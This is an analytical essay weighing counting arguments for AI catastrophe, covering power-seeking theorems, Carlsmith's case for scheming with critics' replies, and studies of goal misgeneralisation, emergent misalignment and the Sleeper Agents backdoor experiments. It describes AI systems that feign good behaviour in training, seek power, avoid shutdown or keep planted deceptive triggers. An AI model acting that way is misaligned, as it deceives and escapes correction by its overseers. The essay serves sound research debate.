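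*If AIs are trained on human data...*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, answers this kind of objection by agreeing that such training helps, but not by much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, instead of Shakespeare's collected works. The monkeys are astronomically more likely to succeed, but the task is still hopeless. This comparison leaves out the whole point of the objection, which is that AIs learn from human data, while the monkeys don't learn from Shakespeare's text. Their better reply, in the same article, is that an AI can learn the word "kindness" without being motivated by kindness.

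*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future, and gives examples of how an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. It might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nearly all life forms are people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

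These cases show that a near miss could be terrible, but not how often training would produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe them as examples rather than predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody would have to list every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever humans are trying to do. They think giving an AI that aim would still be very hard with current methods, but the option makes the number of separate human values less important.

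*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another article in the supplement, explains why greater intelligence wouldn't correct a bad goal. Good predictors tend to agree because they are all predicting the same reality, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. The goal is a "free parameter", meaning that skill doesn't determine it. Training might, though, so the goal isn't necessarily random.

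Counting possible goals matters most to the book's confidence. Just before saying that alignment is vanishingly unlikely, Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". *IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how both could be true. You can't predict the winning number, but you can be confident it won't be yours. The comparison works if training scatters goals widely. If training leaves goals unpredictable only within a region close to human values, the same ignorance justifies much less pessimism. The book's case therefore rests mostly on its claims about training, but it is hard to get from them to "vanishingly unlikely" without some counting.

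### Would most goals lead an AI to seek power?

An AI with the wrong goals might still be harmless, so people who expect danger usually also argue that most goals would lead an AI to seek power, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost anything.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of this step in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He imagines an agent whose goals are generated at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. One option gives the agent more power than another if it keeps open everything the other does and something else. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power.

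For example, suppose going left allows a choice among ten outcomes, while going right leads to just one of those ten. If the agent values no two outcomes equally, then nine times out of ten its favourite is available only on the left. Otherwise it can reach its favourite either way and flips a coin, so it goes left 95 percent of the time overall.

Tarsney also proves a stronger result, which doesn't depend on how many goals there are of each kind. If an option expands what an agent can achieve in every direction, as extra energy or money might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so perhaps neither result applies to them. Tarsney expects the reasoning to be more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

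David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a related theorem. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no exits. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can only ever do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there.

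If a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. That also casts doubt on the conclusion about shutdown. Tarsney's first result is open to a similar worry about what counts as a separate outcome, but his stronger result avoids it because it holds for every agent that has any preferences.

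Thorstad also points out that wanting power is different from being willing to do anything to get it. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning it can never be fully satisfied, which gives the AI a reason to want more resources. For example, if an AI has 100 independent preferences, each with a 3 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance of having at least one is about 95 percent. Carlsmith replies that one such preference gives the AI a reason to take over, but its other motives or the risk of failing could outweigh that reason unless taking over is very easy.

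### What odds did Yudkowsky's bet imply?

Yudkowsky's 2008 bet with Unknown is a rough measure of his confidence. He owes Unknown $1,000 if someone builds a superintelligent AI with no attention to its safety and the world survives. Unknown had to pay $10 up front because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

The terms amount to odds of 99 to 1, so Yudkowsky breaks even, before interest, if the scenario has a 1 percent chance. If he invests the $10 at 5 percent a year above inflation, it grows to about $43 in thirty years, which raises the break-even chance to about 4.3 percent.

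That is the chance of the whole scenario, including someone building the careless AI. If Yudkowsky thought there was a 50 percent chance of someone building it, the 1 percent figure would imply that he gave the world less than a 2 percent chance of surviving it. If he thought there was only a 10 percent chance of someone building it, he could have put the chance of survival as high as 10 percent and still considered the bet fair.

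In the comments under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Unknown later specified that, for the bet, the AI must be clearly more intelligent than any human, and that a week would be long enough to see whether the world survived. Another commenter wondered how Unknown would ever prove that the designers had paid no attention to safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers, so Yudkowsky may owe nothing even if one of them builds a superintelligence and everyone survives.

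## Does the way neural networks are trained defeat the argument?

AI companies train a network until it behaves well, so the goals that matter are those that survive training. The counting argument can be adapted to this case. Many goals other than the intended one would also produce good behaviour in training, so training will probably instil one of those instead. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the same reason for expecting an AI to miss its training target: "there are many ways to perform well in training."

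### Carlsmith's two arguments about scheming

The best-known version concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. Suppose an AI wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible a century from now, and understands that its developers are training it and will change its goals if it misbehaves. It has a reason to do whatever they reward until they release it. An AI that wanted staples would have the same reason. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific motive, such as wanting to do the task or to earn the reward.

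In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith drew two arguments from this asymmetry. According to the "strict" counting argument, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible AIs that earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. According to the weaker "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

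Carlsmith relies mainly on the hazy version, because training might actively favour non-schemers however few they are. He admits this version is "not especially principled", but something like it accounts for much of the probability he gives to scheming.

### A parody about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody that has the same structure in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on the AI Optimists blog. A network that generalises, meaning that it gives right answers to problems it hasn't seen, must compute something fairly specific, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on other problems. There are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a memoriser.

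Their numbers come from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set contained 992 problems. Requiring the right answer to all of them cuts the total by a factor of more than 10^4,266, but about 10^430,096,561 assignments remain. A typical one would get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right by luck. If training picked among these assignments at random, the network would be useless at addition, but in practice such networks do generalise.

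Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse if engineers adjust the training settings to the width. This also counts against the parody, which implies that larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions, most of them bad.

Networks can represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by "poisoning" some networks, rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on the test, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training avoided these solutions and found a network that scored 98.5 percent, even though many of the bad networks had similar internal numbers.

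Belrose and Pope conclude from this that the principle of indifference is invalid and that, without it, there is almost no reason left to expect scheming. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

A defender could still borrow Huemer's restriction and apply indifference only to goals, on the grounds that goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's "goal" is just a way of describing its behaviour. They imagine hospital software that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but it wouldn't lead the software to blackmail the administrator into cancelling all surgery.

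That seems right about software that scores a list of plans, but it is less convincing about an AI that plans as people do. Carlsmith replied that when he buys a flight to New York, his goal of going there really does explain the purchase.

The figure of 0.1 percent is also hard to derive from the parody. The commenter Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict argument is very weak but pointed out that developers might reward scheming by mistake, a possibility that doesn't depend on counting. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, credited much of today's good generalisation to years of research on preventing memorisation. The first networks able to scheme might do so by default, before anyone has done similar research on preventing it.

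Engineers catch a memoriser by giving it fresh problems, but a schemer would solve those too, as long as it suspected a test. When ordinarily trained networks succeed on fresh problems, that is therefore excellent evidence that ordinary training avoids memorisers, but much weaker evidence that it avoids schemers.

### Counting settings instead of functions

Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorem Thorstad criticised, drew a narrower conclusion in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He argued that both the parody and the argument about scheming are wrong to count functions, which are complete tables of inputs and outputs. Training adjusts parameters, the numbers inside the network, and many parameter settings can produce the same function.

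Counting settings instead of functions can reverse the result. Imagine a toy network with 20 on-off switches. A simple rule needs five switches in particular positions and works whatever the other 15 do, so 32,768 settings produce it. Each way of memorising the data fixes 18 switches, which leaves four settings. If there are 1,000 ways to memorise the data, they outnumber the simple rule by 1,000 to 1, but the simple rule has about eight times as many settings as all of them combined.

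Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of settings leads to scheming, which is far harder than counting functions. Until someone does that, he considers the argument to be about zero evidence for scheming. He doesn't claim scheming is impossible, and he still worries about people deliberately turning AIs into agents and giving them large-scale projects.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments on the AI Optimists post that he had never meant to count functions. He offered an exercise in which some data points lie on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, because anyone can pad the shortest one with comments that do nothing. It is therefore a mistake to argue that there is only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorise the points.

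Carlsmith explains that Hubinger prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, every extra bit halves the program's probability. Storing 992 sums in a table takes about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition fits into 1,000 bits (an invented figure), it is about 2^13,200 times as likely as the table. Under this way of counting, we should expect networks to learn to add, so the parody doesn't refute it.

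Belrose objected that random programs are a poor model of neural networks. Hubinger was willing to count the parameter settings of real networks instead, but conceded that nobody understands those networks well enough to do this effectively. His reply shows that a counting argument can be mathematically sound, but it doesn't supply the number that the argument about scheming depends on.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are the same consideration. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify one goal. A design that leaves those bits open is 20 bits simpler, and for the same reason it covers about a million goals. Byrnes added that an AI with almost any of those goals could do well in training by scheming, so training wouldn't filter them out.

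This assumes that the goal occupies a separate slot that can be left blank while the rest of the mind works. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build such a slot, since it is usually more efficient to specialise the whole network for its task. Byrnes also assumes that the AI is capable of scheming. He grants that counting gives negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. He also grants that deception takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

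### What work does counting do?

It is unclear why the number of cases should matter if some are much more probable than others. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's post on LessWrong made this point with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between 0.57 and 0.63. That range covers only 6 percent of the possible values, but an antiprediction that the true value lies outside it would probably be wrong.

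A defender answered that one can multiply the number of cases by their relative probabilities, and that most goals are still misaligned under every reasonable weighting. The reviewer asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out everything that deep learning already does well. Chatbots, for example, follow instructions they have never seen, even in other languages when most of their instruction training was in English, so an argument that training never gives people what they want must be wrong.

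Carlsmith defended the hazy argument differently. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If each restaurant were equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food would be 91 percent. Carlsmith says only that the chance should be "hefty". Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but that gives us little reason to change our minds about dinner. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it was reasonable to take memorisation seriously before the evidence came in, and that its absence doesn't settle the question of scheming.

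He also returned to the example of Mortimer Snodgrass, who lives in a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. It seems sensible to put the chance that Mortimer is the murderer near one in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to pick murderers fairly, as people design dice to land fairly. Belrose and Pope don't explain how to reach that answer without some form of indifference.

Evidence about Bob's tastes would be much more useful than the number of restaurants. For neural networks, the equivalent would be a property that training favours and schemers lack. Belrose and Pope suggest smoothness. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. But Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the change, so it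 isn't obvious that training would treat it as irregular. Simplicity is another candidate, but schemers may have simple goals. Carlsmith still thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires counts against it more than simple goals count in its favour.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives counting arguments some weight, but less weight the further the count is from how people actually train AIs. One commenter who defended counting offered admittedly made-up numbers. A superintelligent network with random settings might have one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly. Training on human text might raise that to about 20 percent, and later training to about 50 percent. Even in this defence, the final figure comes from guesses about training and hardly depends on the starting count.

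### What have trained systems done?

An older experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how training can instil the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept going right and often ignored it. Its generalisation was imperfect but structured, since out of countless behaviours that fit the training levels, it learned an obvious look-alike of the intended one. The LessWrong reviewer noted that putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. That is encouraging, although the researchers knew which look-alike to rule out, and the agent was far too simple to scheme.

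A bias toward simple functions helps explain the result. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. About 3 × 10^38 functions can do that, most of them complicated. Random parameter settings produced any given simple function so much more often than any given complicated one that the bias offset the greater number of complicated functions. This is direct evidence against assuming a random draw in which every function is equally likely. It doesn't show that training will produce the intended goal, because "what these people praise" may be no more complicated than "what these people want".

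Training on one narrow task can also change an AI's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised the enslavement of humans and gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

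A follow-up by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, suggests why. They trained models to give bad medical advice and found that general bad behaviour fitted the data more efficiently than bad behaviour confined to medicine. They had to penalise changes in behaviour outside medicine to get the narrow version. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

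A random draw of goals would be very unlikely to produce anything so recognisable. The models seem to have picked up a familiar human idea, something like "be a villain", from examples of one kind of bad conduct. This supports the view that networks generalise in ways they learned from human text. It is also alarming, since nobody asked for a villain and the developers might not have thought to test for one.

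Hubinger cites his team's *Sleeper Agents* experiments (2024) as evidence that training doesn't remove deception. The team trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, and later safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the larger models. Alex Turner replied that removing a planted behaviour is different from preventing one that arises by itself. The experiments tested whether deception survives safety training once it exists, but they didn't test a random draw of goals or how an ordinary network generalises.
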